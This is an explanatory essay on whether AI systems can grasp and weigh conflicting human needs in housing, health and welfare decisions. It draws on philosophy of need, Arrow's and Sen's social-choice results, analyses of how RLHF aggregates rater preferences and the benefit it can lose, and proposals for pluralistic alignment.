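# Whether AI systems can understand human needs well enough to be trusted in critical parts of society

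## What is being asked, and what is the argument for doubt?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help hospitals, welfare agencies, housing offices and courts make decisions about people, and governments plan to automate more of this work. Many of these decisions are critical, meaning a wrong one can seriously harm someone's health, income, housing, liberty or safety. Whether anyone should trust an AI system with them depends on how well it can understand what people need and on what else trust requires. Some writers doubt that any system could meet these requirements, because people need different things and their needs conflict.

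Suppose a city housing officer, or a program, has to give one vacant flat to one of three families. The flat is dry, on the ground floor, and has two bedrooms. In the first family, a seven-year-old with severe asthma sleeps in a room with black mould. In the second, a mother and her two children have left a violent man and sleep on a friend's floor. The mother's own needs conflict, because the flat is two streets from the sister who minds her children and four streets from the man she left. The third family lives on a fourth floor without a lift, and the grandmother, who uses a wheelchair, has not been outside since spring. They have waited nine years, far longer than the others.

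### Needs, preferences and values

All three families want the flat, which is a fact about their preferences. A *preference* is what a person would choose or says she wants. A *need* is something she must have to avoid serious harm or live a decent life, whether or not she asks for it. Preferences and needs often differ. Small children rarely want the food they need, and many adults want things they could do without.

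Brock and Miller (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, describe several attempts to define needs. The philosopher David Wiggins ties need to harm. It makes sense to ask what Mary needs a hat for, but it is bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean diaper for, because avoiding harm is already part of what the word means there. Wiggins then grades needs by how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, and whether anything else would do instead. The last test separates two cases in the housing office. The asthmatic child needs dry air, which a repair crew might supply where he lives now, whereas no repair will make his neighbour's violent ex-partner go away.

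Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from two basic needs, physical health and autonomy (the mental competence to deliberate and choose). From these they derive a longer list of needs that researchers can measure, including protective housing, physical security and security in childhood. Each of the three families therefore has a need on the list, but the list does not rank them.

Manfred Max-Neef and his co-authors would object to how the case describes the families. In *Human Scale Development* (Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, 1989), they argue that fundamental needs are few and the same in every culture and period. They name nine, including subsistence, protection, affection and freedom. They class food and shelter as *satisfiers*, the means by which people meet needs, and argue that satisfiers vary while the needs themselves do not.

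*Values* are a person's convictions about what matters, including whose need should come first. An officer who favours the third family because it has queued for nine years is applying a value, fairness to those who wait, and no further fact about anyone's health would prove her wrong. Needs also don't always outweigh preferences. Brock and Miller repeat James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which their health arguably requires, and a library extension, which they would much rather have. It would be odd to insist that they choose the equipment because they need it more.

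Some researchers have called for "needs-aware AI", whose designers would state in measurable terms which needs a system should serve, build those needs into how it makes choices, and check afterwards whether it met them. These researchers admit that no definition of need is accepted across disciplines, and that meeting one need routinely means leaving another unmet. Their proposal might well help an office notice the grandmother, but it does not settle whether her needs should come first.

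### What "understand" could mean

To *recognise* a need is to name it from a description of the situation, as when a system is told about the mould and the asthma and answers that the child needs dry air. To *predict* a need is to work out what a particular person needs, including things nobody has mentioned, such as a bathroom door wide enough for a wheelchair. To *weigh* needs is to give each the importance it deserves in a decision. A system could be excellent at recognising needs but very bad at weighing them, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one ability for evidence of the other.

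It seems that a machine could, in principle, recognize and predict needs. McLeod (2011) argues in *Knowledge of Need* that nobody feels a need directly, even their own. People feel thirst and infer from it and other signs that they need water, much as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The inference can fail, since a patient with a stomach injury may be thirsty but need to avoid drinking. If McLeod is right, a lack of feelings does not by itself prevent a machine from knowing what people need, but the machine must have the signs. Signs of the needs everyone shares are easier to get than signs of what McLeod calls particular needs, such as one person's need for dialysis, which depend on that person's genes, surroundings and life history.

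In *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent*, Danielsen and Roeser (2025) defend a much stronger doubt. They hold that human values grow out of needs, that emotions express those values, and that an AI system cannot reason according to fundamental human values at all, because it has no body and so no needs like ours. This seems weak as an objection to recognition, since male obstetricians know a good deal about childbirth. It has more force against weighing, because they think that moral judgment requires compassion and that only a vulnerable being can feel compassion. A further question is whether a fair allocation requires a decider who feels compassion, or only decisions that a compassionate person could endorse.

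Relying on a system also differs from trusting it. A tenant relies on a lift when she steps in expecting it to work, but when she trusts an official, she also expects him to treat her as he should. Philosophers disagree about whether it could ever be appropriate to expect this of a machine.

### How a language model learns what people approve of

Much of the recent optimism concerns language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous amount of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuations slightly more probable. At this stage the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful.

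Developers then usually apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In outline, the model writes two answers to the same request and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second program, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score that predicts what raters would pick. In a common version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

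$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. The reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one nobody can measure directly. The score stands in for human approval, which itself stands in for whatever made the answer worth approving.

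This procedure relies on the preferences of raters, who are usually not the people living with the mould. The raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. But according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the training reduced their judgments to a single signal, in which a deep moral commitment counted the same as a surface preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers who try to give AI systems human values rarely define what values are.

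People's preferences change over time, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a snapshot of them can misrepresent longer-term commitments. A measure of satisfied preferences also cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want. Training towards popular answers narrows the range of responses. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), optimising for human preferences covered less of the variety in human responses than weighting the same responses equally. That result concerns how people respond, not what they need, but it is some reason to worry about applicants whose situation is unusual.

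A proxy can track its target closely, so none of this shows that a trained model judges needs badly. Finding out how closely the proxy tracks its target in this case requires testing.

### The argument, step by step

The argument for doubt does not depend on language models in particular. It applies to a points system on a spreadsheet just as well:

1. Critical decisions turn on what people need.
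2. People's needs differ and conflict, both between people and within one person.
3. No neutral rule settles every such conflict, where a neutral rule is one that nobody affected has good reason to reject, whatever her own needs and values.
4. A machine that makes the decisions must still follow some rule, which its makers either write down or have it learn from data.
5. Therefore it will settle some conflicts in ways that some of the people affected have reason to reject.

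Premise 1 is too strong. When a court decides whether a man committed a burglary, it is deciding what he did, and his needs are not relevant until sentencing. But the premise is close to true for housing, welfare and the rationing of medical care.

Max-Neef's account challenges premise 2, since it denies that fundamental needs differ. The argument survives fairly easily, because it requires only that needs conflict, and scarcity alone produces conflict. Three families with an identical need for protection still cannot all move into one flat. Max-Neef and his co-authors themselves treat trade-offs as a normal part of satisfying needs.

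The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Voting theorists have proved that no method of combining people's rankings meets every reasonable condition at once, but the difficulty also arises in much simpler cases. In an example Brock and Miller give in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of a healthy diet, another is 500 short, and there are only 600 to hand out.

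- If each receives food in proportion to her shortfall, the first gets 400 and the second 200. The first is then still 600 short and the second only 300, which hardly looks like attending to the needier person.
- If the aim is to leave them equally short, the first gets 550 and the second 50, and each lacks 450. But where some people benefit very little from what they receive, as some gravely ill patients do, this rule can pour everything into them for almost no gain.
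- If the aim is to leave as little unmet need as possible in total, the food should go to whoever's body makes better use of it, and a person with a large need that is expensive to meet may get nothing.

Brock and Miller consider an obvious fix, which is to give extra weight to the needs of the worst off. With enough people in the queue, though, the weighted sum will still be higher for curing a great many minor headaches than for one kidney transplant, unless somebody sets a threshold below which needs do not count. The outcome then depends on where that threshold is set. Brock and Miller conclude that under scarcity there is no uniquely defensible way to define distribution according to need.

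This does not establish premise 3. Several rules can be defensible without giving the losers under one of them good reason to reject it. The third family might lose the flat and still accept the result because the council had debated the points system in public, or because the office drew lots among the three. A defender of the argument has to show that no such procedure would be neutral either. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics, and having more families than flats does not prove it.

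Premise 4 applies to people as well as machines. A human officer has *discretion*, the authority to depart from a rule or a score in a particular case, and she may be unable to state any rule that she follows. A trained model's rule is not written down in readable form either. But one model can apply the same learned pattern, with any errors in it, to every applicant in the country, whereas a thousand officers will err in different ways.

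Finally, the conclusion does not mention trust. Getting from 5 to "nobody should trust the machine" requires the further premise that people should not trust a decision-maker who sometimes rules against them in ways they have reason to reject. By that standard, people should trust few judges or doctors.

### Three writers who doubt

The literature contains several related arguments, most of them about *alignment*, the project of making AI systems act as people want or value. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five all the time because their interests diverge, and some of their preferences may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure can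 rank them against each other. Miller complains that researchers tend to picture either one user or the whole of humanity, and skip the families, platoons and companies in between, where conflicts of interest are common. He writes about preferences and interests rather than needs, but his example extends easily to needs, since a toddler who wants to climb the stairs needs a safety gate. He guessed that there was at least a 70 percent chance that others had already considered his point exhaustively.

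Magnus Vinding, in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, goes further and argues that the problem has no precise solution even in principle. One reason he gives is that people's values are inconsistent with each other. Some philosophers think no sentient beings should exist in future and others want a vast number, and no single goal can fit both views. He also argues that even one person's values are incomplete and unstable. Her brain holds far too little information to settle every dilemma that will arise, and a small amount of new information can reverse her view of a case. Vinding reports that a modest number of arguments changed his own moral theory. He concludes that the most anyone can hope for is coarse rules that embody a compromise between people who disagree. His examples of disagreement are far removed from the work of a housing office, and people who differ over the ideal size of the future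 population may well agree that the child should not breathe mould. His point about one person seems more useful here, because a council that writes its points system this year has no view yet on cases that nobody there has imagined.

In *Why humans can't trust AI*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted, Bailey (2023) argues from opacity rather than conflict. He says trust depends on being able to predict what others will do and on expecting them to act as they should, and he thinks AI meets neither condition. Nobody can look through a self-driving car's trillions of parameters to find out why it did or did not swerve when a child ran into the road, and the system does not adjust its behavior, as people do, to ethical norms and to how others see it. He argues that this matters most in critical systems, by which he means electric grids, the internet and the military. Keeping a human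 in charge of each decision helps for now, but he doubts that it can last once systems feed into one another faster than people can intervene.

Bailey's argument is independent of the numbered one, because if he is right, even a system that settled every conflict of needs perfectly would not deserve trust. Parts of his argument are out of date, since language models now give reasons for their answers on request and revise those answers when a user objects. However, a fluent explanation does not guarantee that the model reached its answer that way.

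### Four replies

People who think this doubt is overdone make four main replies. The first is that language models already judge what people need about as well as people do, and are improving, so we should ask how often they get it wrong. The second is that human decision-makers face the same conflicts. Miller partly concedes this when he compares his robot to a butler or a nanny dealing with a family's quarrels. The third disputes premise 4, arguing that a system need not apply one standard to everyone and might adapt to each person within limits set by a community. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* credits this idea, called "personalisation within bounds", to Kirk and colleagues. The fourth is that many critical decisions involve no deep conflict. One of Miller's first commenters suggested this with the example of a person dying of cancer, whom almost everybody would want to save.

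## Can conflicting needs be combined into one standard?

A clinic has money for one new service. It could hire a mental health nurse, buy a dental chair, or run a van for patients who cannot travel. The patients fall into three groups of equal size, and each group ranks the options by its own needs:

- Families living with severe mental illness want the nurse most, then the van, then the chair.
- People in outlying villages want the van most, then the chair, then the nurse.
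- People with untreated dental disease want the chair most, then the nurse, then the van.

The manager puts the options to a vote two at a time. The nurse beats the van by two to one, because the families and the dental patients prefer it. The van beats the chair by two to one, with the votes of the families and the villagers. Yet the chair beats the nurse by two to one, with the votes of the villagers and the dental patients.

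Each group's ranking is consistent. The circle, which theorists call a *Condorcet cycle*, appears only when the manager combines the rankings. Whichever service the manager picks, there is another that two-thirds of the patients would rather have had. This seems to support premise 3 of the argument for doubt, that no neutral rule settles every conflict of needs, although majority voting may just be a bad rule and a better one may exist.

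### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits this hope. Suppose that two or more people each rank three or more options. A rule takes their rankings, and no other information, and returns one ranking for the group, which may contain ties but no cycles. Arrow asked four things of the rule:

- It should work for every combination of rankings that people might have.
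- If everyone ranks A above B, the group ranking should put A above B.
- The group's order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of some third option.
- There should be no dictator, meaning no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails because some combinations of rankings, including the clinic's, produce a cycle. The *Borda count* gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. It never produces a cycle, but it breaks the third condition. If each of the clinic's groups counts as one voter, the nurse, the van and the chair tie with three points each. Now suppose the dealer offers a second van, identical except for its worn seats, and every group ranks it just below the first. The first van then gets six points, the nurse five, the chair four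 and the worn van three. The first van now wins, although no group has changed how it ranks the first van, the nurse and the chair.

Arrow proved that every rule of this kind fails for some combination of rankings, but not how often such combinations occur. If the clinic were choosing a closing time, and each patient had a favourite hour and liked other hours less the further they were from it, majority voting would produce no cycles. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists restrictions like this among the ways to escape the impossibility. But *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that even with three people, a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. Any such calculation must assume something about how varied people's rankings are, and a cycle among low-ranked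 options, such as the fortieth, forty-first and forty-second best uses of a clinic's money, would not matter in practice.

Arrow's theorem applies to a committee of doctors as much as to a computer. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to raters who judge AI outputs, and adds a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose each person should have the final say over at least one pair of options that concerns only her, such as whether she takes a sedative or stays awake. A rule that works for all combinations of preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee this right to at most one person. This matters for any system meant to respect both a patient's wishes about her own body and everyone's preferences about everything.

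### Sen's reply: use more information

Sen thought Arrow's framework allowed too little information. Suppose three people share a cake and vote by self-interest. Any two of them will vote to take the third person's slice, even if the third is the poorest. Their rankings don't record who is poor, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot take poverty into account.

Adding information about how strongly each person feels, on a scale of her own, does not help. Nobody can tell whether one person's 7 is more than another's 4, and Sen proved that the impossibility survives. The way out opens when someone can compare gains and losses *between* people. Suppose the clinic's manager could measure, on one scale from 0 to 1, how much serious harm each service would prevent for each group:

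| | Nurse | Van | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with severe mental illness | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Villagers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dental patients | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

These invented figures fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but their totals put the nurse first, the chair second and the van last. Adding a second van would not change that order.

The manager still has to decide how to combine the numbers. Adding them up favours the nurse, who does nothing for the villagers. If the three groups start out equally badly off, a manager who wants the least-helped group to gain as much as possible will buy the chair, since it gives every group at least 0.2. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates a well-known argument for adding, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences about risky prospects satisfy certain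 standard axioms, and that society's preferences satisfy them too, treat people symmetrically, and are indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual benefits. People who would buy the chair usually reject the premise that society should treat risk as a prudent individual does. Richer information therefore removes the impossibility but leaves a disagreement about fairness, which a council can debate.

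It is difficult to compare how strongly different people wish for something. Two applicants may both say they want a flat "very much", and people who are used to hardship often ask for little. Needs seem easier to compare. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However much the man wants the monument, his claim to other people's help in building it is weaker than his claim to help with food would be. The strength of a claim of need depends on harm, which often leaves signs that others can check, such as hospital admissions, lost weight, or the months since a grandmother last went outside.

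The comparisons can also be rough. Sen remarked that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even without an exact scale for either. Suppose the manager knows only that the nurse would be worth between 0.6 and 0.9 to the families. The nurse's total is then between 1.1 and 1.4, so it is no longer clear whether she scores higher than the chair, but both still clearly score higher than the van. Rough comparisons of need will often rule out bad options without identifying a single best one.

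### How RLHF combines judgments

Developers of language models rarely choose an aggregation rule openly, but when raters disagree, the reward model's scores still resolve the disagreement in some way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, which may not reflect society's preferences.

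Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024 that the implicit rule is, in an idealised case, the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this literature, give a short proof. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score it likes, independently of the others. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each answer *y*,

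$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \sum_{z} P(y \text{ preferred to } z)$$

where *z* runs over the other answers. The left side is how often the fitted scores predict that *y* will win, and the right side is how often it actually wins. If the prediction were too low, raising *y*'s score would improve the fit. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, the scores must put the answers in the same order as their average win rates. And an average win rate is a Borda count, up to scaling. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, when he was working out how to rank players in tournaments.

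Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use an example with five people and three colours to show what this can do. Three people like blue best, then red, then green. The other two like red best, then green, then blue. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins seven of the fifteen comparisons, blue six and green two. So a model trained by RLHF would lean towards red, although most of the people like blue best.

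This is not obviously a mistake, because red is nobody's last choice. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the Borda count favours breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That often produces sensible compromises, but it is worrying for needs that few people have. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a partner's jealousy, and one possible answer includes advice on how to leave safely. That advice may be vital for a small number of people but slightly off-putting to most raters. The answer would then lose most of its comparisons, and its score would not reflect how much was at stake for the people who needed it.

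Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang have shown that these near-duplicates can change the rewards assigned to unrelated answers. They propose giving less weight to answers that have many similar ones. This works, but someone has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count.

Real reward models also depart from the idealised case, because one set of parameters has to score every answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. Such a model fails a minimal requirement for combining opinions, which is to respect a unanimous preference. The proof shows only that this failure is possible, and I know of no reason to think it is common.

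### How much benefit can get lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how far these methods can fall short of what people would benefit from most. In their model, each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each option. The chance that she picks X over Y follows the Bradley-Terry formula, except that her own extra benefit from X, multiplied by a number β (beta), replaces the gap between two shared scores. β measures how reliably people's choices follow their benefits. At β = 0, everyone picks at random. At β = 5, a person who gains 0.1 more from X than from Y picks X about 62 percent of the time, and at β = 50 she picks it more than 99 percent of the time.

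Suppose a hundred patients compare two ways of spending their clinic's next grant: a second receptionist or an interpreter. Sixty patients speak the doctors' language. They get a benefit of 0.6 from the receptionist and 0.5 from the interpreter, who stops appointments from overrunning. The other forty cannot understand the doctor, and they get 0 from the receptionist and 0.9 from the interpreter. The average benefit is 0.36 for the receptionist and 0.66 for the interpreter, so the interpreter is a much better choice.

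At β = 5, the sixty choose almost at random, and about 38 percent of their votes go to Y. The forty choose Y about 99 percent of the time, so Y wins about 62 percent of all comparisons, which is the right result. At β = 50, nearly all of the sixty pick X and all of the forty pick Y, so X wins about 60 percent. Above a β of about 16, X wins the majority, and a method that follows these comparisons hires the receptionist and delivers 55 percent of the possible benefit.

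More reliable choices give a worse result because noise carries information about how much people care. When people choose noisily, those who barely care split their votes and largely cancel out, while those with a lot at stake vote together. Once everybody reliably picks the option that is better for them, a gap of 0.1 produces the same vote as a gap of 0.9, and the data no longer show how badly the forty need an interpreter.

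*Distortion* puts a number on this kind of loss. It is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a method delivers, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues proved that, however many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when each person makes one comparison and there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so in some cases no method covered by the bound secures more than about 39 percent of the achievable average benefit. At β = 50 it is about 25, which leaves 4 percent. If each person makes several comparisons, a sufficiently clever method might find clues in how one person's answers fit together. The bound then covers only methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other option by majority vote. Most respectable voting rules belong to this class.

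The proof uses a population like those that welfare offices serve. A small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one special option and nothing from any other. The large majority gets nothing from the special option and a tiny benefit from each of the others. At β = 5, if that tiny benefit is 0.02 and the minority is just under 5 percent of the population, every comparison is a tie on average. The special option does about two and a half times as much good as any other, but the data look the same whichever option is special, so no method can identify it better than chance.

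RLHF does worse than the bound, and an alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* matches it exactly. Instead of scoring answers, Nash learning treats the choice as a game between two players. Each picks a mixture of answers and wins when raters prefer hers, and the goal is to find a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. In the clinic's cycle, that means giving each service a one-third chance. The mixture at least ties with every rival, including the option that is really best. Gölz and colleagues show that at β = 5, anything that ties with the best option must provide at least 39 percent of its benefit. The option that RLHF favours only has to do well against rivals on average, which is a weaker guarantee. Their upper bound on RLHF's distortion is the square of the distortion figure for Nash learning, or about 6.4 at β = 5.

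The gap can be much wider in practice because developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The scores of two other answers then depend mainly on how often people prefer each one to the popular answer. An answer that a tiny minority loves can therefore score higher than one that modestly benefits the majority. The trained model cannot move far enough to give the popular answer, so it gives the minority's favourite. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

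### Are the worst cases realistic?

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), again including Haghtalab, re-examined the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace it to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. For a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, they show that without any mismatch the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but according to the paper's summary for general readers, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. An extreme mismatch is probably avoidable, because in the standard procedure developers draw the answers for comparison from the model they are about to train. The paper answers the exponential result well but does not change the lower bound, which still grows in proportion to β.

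Xiao and colleagues defend RLHF on other grounds. They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of answers, which they consider realistic because a second label would double the cost. Under that assumption, if some answer beats every other answer, RLHF will give it the highest score. But one answer "beats" another here if a single rater prefers it, and a different rater might have chosen the other way. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF reproduces its data faithfully, but it gives little assurance that the data represent the people affected. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour largely incidental to the cost constraint. For pairs with several labels, they recommend taking a majority vote before fitting the scores. That would restore the usual majority properties, but in the interpreter example at β = 50 it would still lead to hiring the receptionist.

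One can also reply that worst cases are rare. The proof of the lower bound needs a population balanced so that every comparison ties, and real populations will hardly ever be balanced that way. RLHF probably works well where most people want roughly the same thing from a chatbot. The reply is weaker for critical decisions. The interpreter example didn't need such a balance, and in health care and welfare the needs of a few people with a great deal at stake often conflict with those of many people with a little at stake.

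A better reply, I think, goes back to Sen.

The lower bound holds because the comparisons provide so little information. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split between strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, given certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to choose also provides some information about how much they care. So the loss comes largely from how developers collect judgments, which they could change. Other researchers would give up the single standard and train systems that represent several groups separately.

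### Goods that no scale can rank

All of this assumes that each person's benefits can be measured on one scale, which some philosophers deny. Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that people rightly value many things, that these sometimes conflict, and that they cannot all be graded on a single scale. If he is right, the clinic's table was invalid from the start because it measured psychosis and toothache in the same units.

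Ruth Chang has made a more precise version of the claim. She thinks an option can be better than another, worse, equally good, or, in a fourth possibility that we usually overlook, *on a par* with it. Suppose the manager has studied the nurse and the chair thoroughly and finds neither better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the chair, such as a longer warranty, would make it better than the nurse. But a longer warranty does not seem to settle the choice, which suggests that the two were not equally good.

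If there are cases where neither option is better, and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other, a single score cannot represent them. Any two scores are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, the smallest improvement breaks the tie. Critics can use this against any system with a fixed specification of values, whether its makers write down the weights or train them into a reward model. Such a system will pick a winner in every hard case, including those where neither option is better.

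Not everyone accepts parity. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in these cases, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Others think one option is better and we just don't know which. The dispute has some practical importance, because more data or a more capable model might identify the better option if the manager is merely ignorant, but not if the options are on a par, since then neither is better.

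How much damage would parity do? In a single case, perhaps not much. If the nurse and the chair are on a par, then a system that picks the nurse has made no mistake, since either choice was reasonable. The harm comes from repetition. Suppose that a dry home for an asthmatic child and a safe home for a family fleeing violence are on a par, and that a housing system scores the first slightly higher. Every time two such families compete, the family fleeing violence will lose, on the strength of a difference that does not correspond to anything. A lottery would treat them better, and so would a group of officers who decided such cases differently from one another. (A system could break these ties unpredictably too, but whoever designed it would first have to recognise them as ties.)

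The natural reply is that institutions such as courts and hospitals already settle these conflicts every day. Judges decide how much money to award for a lost leg. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares treatments for different illnesses by the quality-adjusted life years they add, a unit that combines extra time alive with quality of health during that time. These institutions can work without knowing how much sight is truly worth relative to mobility, because they only need a rule that people can accept, and a computer can apply such a rule as well as a clerk can.

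This reply is correct but incomplete, because applying such rules has also required a lot of human judgment. In 1990 health officials in Oregon ranked treatments for the state's poorest patients by calculating costs and benefits. The draft list put capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. After an outcry, the commissioners changed their method and moved many treatments by hand. Countries also settle the same conflict in opposite ways. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, from using a threshold based on quality-adjusted life years to decide what it covers. Disability advocates had long objected that the measure gives less credit for extending the life of someone whose health will remain poor.

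Premise 3 therefore looks right in a modest form, since people who lose under one defensible rule can often point to another that serves them better. People can still adopt a rule, though. Chang holds that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one, and the commitment gives them a reason to keep choosing it. An elected council can make a similar commitment for a town when it decides that violence comes before mould. If a software company sets the same order by choosing raters and fitting scores to their answers, the town has made no such commitment, and its residents may not know that anyone has made the decision.

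## Can a system serve people who disagree without averaging them?

Because of these difficulties, some researchers have stopped looking for one order of priorities. They work on *pluralistic alignment*, the design of AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms it could take, which would handle a request for advice about the end of life very differently.

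Suppose a man with advanced cancer can no longer speak for himself. Another round of chemotherapy might give him a few more weeks but would make him very sick. The alternative is to stop and treat only his pain. His daughter asks a chatbot what the family should do.

### Three forms of pluralism

A system with *Overton pluralism* gives her all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. She reads that some families would continue because every week of life matters, that others would stop to spare him the sickness, and that others would try to work out what he would have chosen.

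Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. These two tests can give different results. Many people may believe in a herbal cure that has no evidence behind it, and a system that listed it beside chemotherapy would mislead a patient. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger of false balance and suggest that the system could also state how much support each answer has. In an earlier method, several models, each trained on one community's views, contributed to an answer that another model summarised. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a single small model to present the range of answers by itself.

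*Steerable pluralism* means the system can adopt a particular perspective on request. If the daughter says her father was a devout Catholic, the answer should follow from Catholic teaching, whatever the developer thinks of it. Broad labels are risky because Catholics disagree with one another, and her father may have had views of his own.

Institutions can steer a model too. A hospital might want a model that applies its written priorities, but checking that it does so would be hard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models across organisations' decisions. In one domain, it found that models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well their way of deciding matched the organisation's. A hospital that inspected only the decisions could not tell which values had produced them.

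With *distributional pluralism*, the system gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70 percent of people would stop the chemotherapy, the system recommends stopping in 70 percent of conversations. This is a bad way to advise the daughter, since the advice she got would depend on luck. Sorensen and colleagues propose it mainly for simulating or surveying a population. An ethics committee might reasonably want a model that estimates public opinion, though the committee would still have to decide which public it meant. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality partly shapes the spread of opinion, so a model that copies the spread may reproduce the inequality. For example, if poorer patients have learned to expect little from hospitals, a model that copies their views accurately will recommend little for them.

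Standard training seems to make models less pluralistic in this distributional sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers with survey answers from several countries, before and after the models were trained to be helpful. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the distance between the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance rose for nearly all the models they tested, although all of them are now several generations old.

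### When there is only one decision

The daughter and her two brothers disagree about whether their father should have the chemotherapy, and no decision can satisfy all three. Overton pluralism may still help, because a fair list of the options and the reasons for each could show them what they actually disagree about. Steering is more likely to do harm, since each sibling may arrive at the hospital with a polished case for the view he or she already held. A distributional system can predict how a thousand other families would decide, which the siblings may find interesting but need not follow.

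Shared places raise the same problem. *LIVS* (2025) collected people's comparisons of images of public spaces, and roughly half ended in a neutral verdict. The paper interprets this as a sign of persistent tension and concludes that no single, fixed alignment can resolve every local conflict. Some of the neutral verdicts may only mean that the two images were about equally good. But a town square can have only one layout, so someone still has to choose one even if a model can draw fifty.

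For choices like this, Sorensen and colleagues discuss a simulated *jury*. Developers select a group of people, estimate how much each of them would value each option, and combine the estimates with a formula. One family of formulas gives an option the score

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{v_1^{\,p} + v_2^{\,p} + \cdots + v_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 - \alpha$$

where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the option's values to the *n* jurors, and α (alpha) sets how much inequality matters. (At α = 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula.) At α = 0 the score is the plain average. As α grows, the score depends more and more on whoever gets least, until nobody else counts.

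With the clinic's figures from the previous section, the formula picks the nurse when α is below about 0.3 and the dental chair when it is higher. No measurement of the patients reveals the right α. Like Sen's approach, the method also needs figures that can be compared between people, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may not be comparable.

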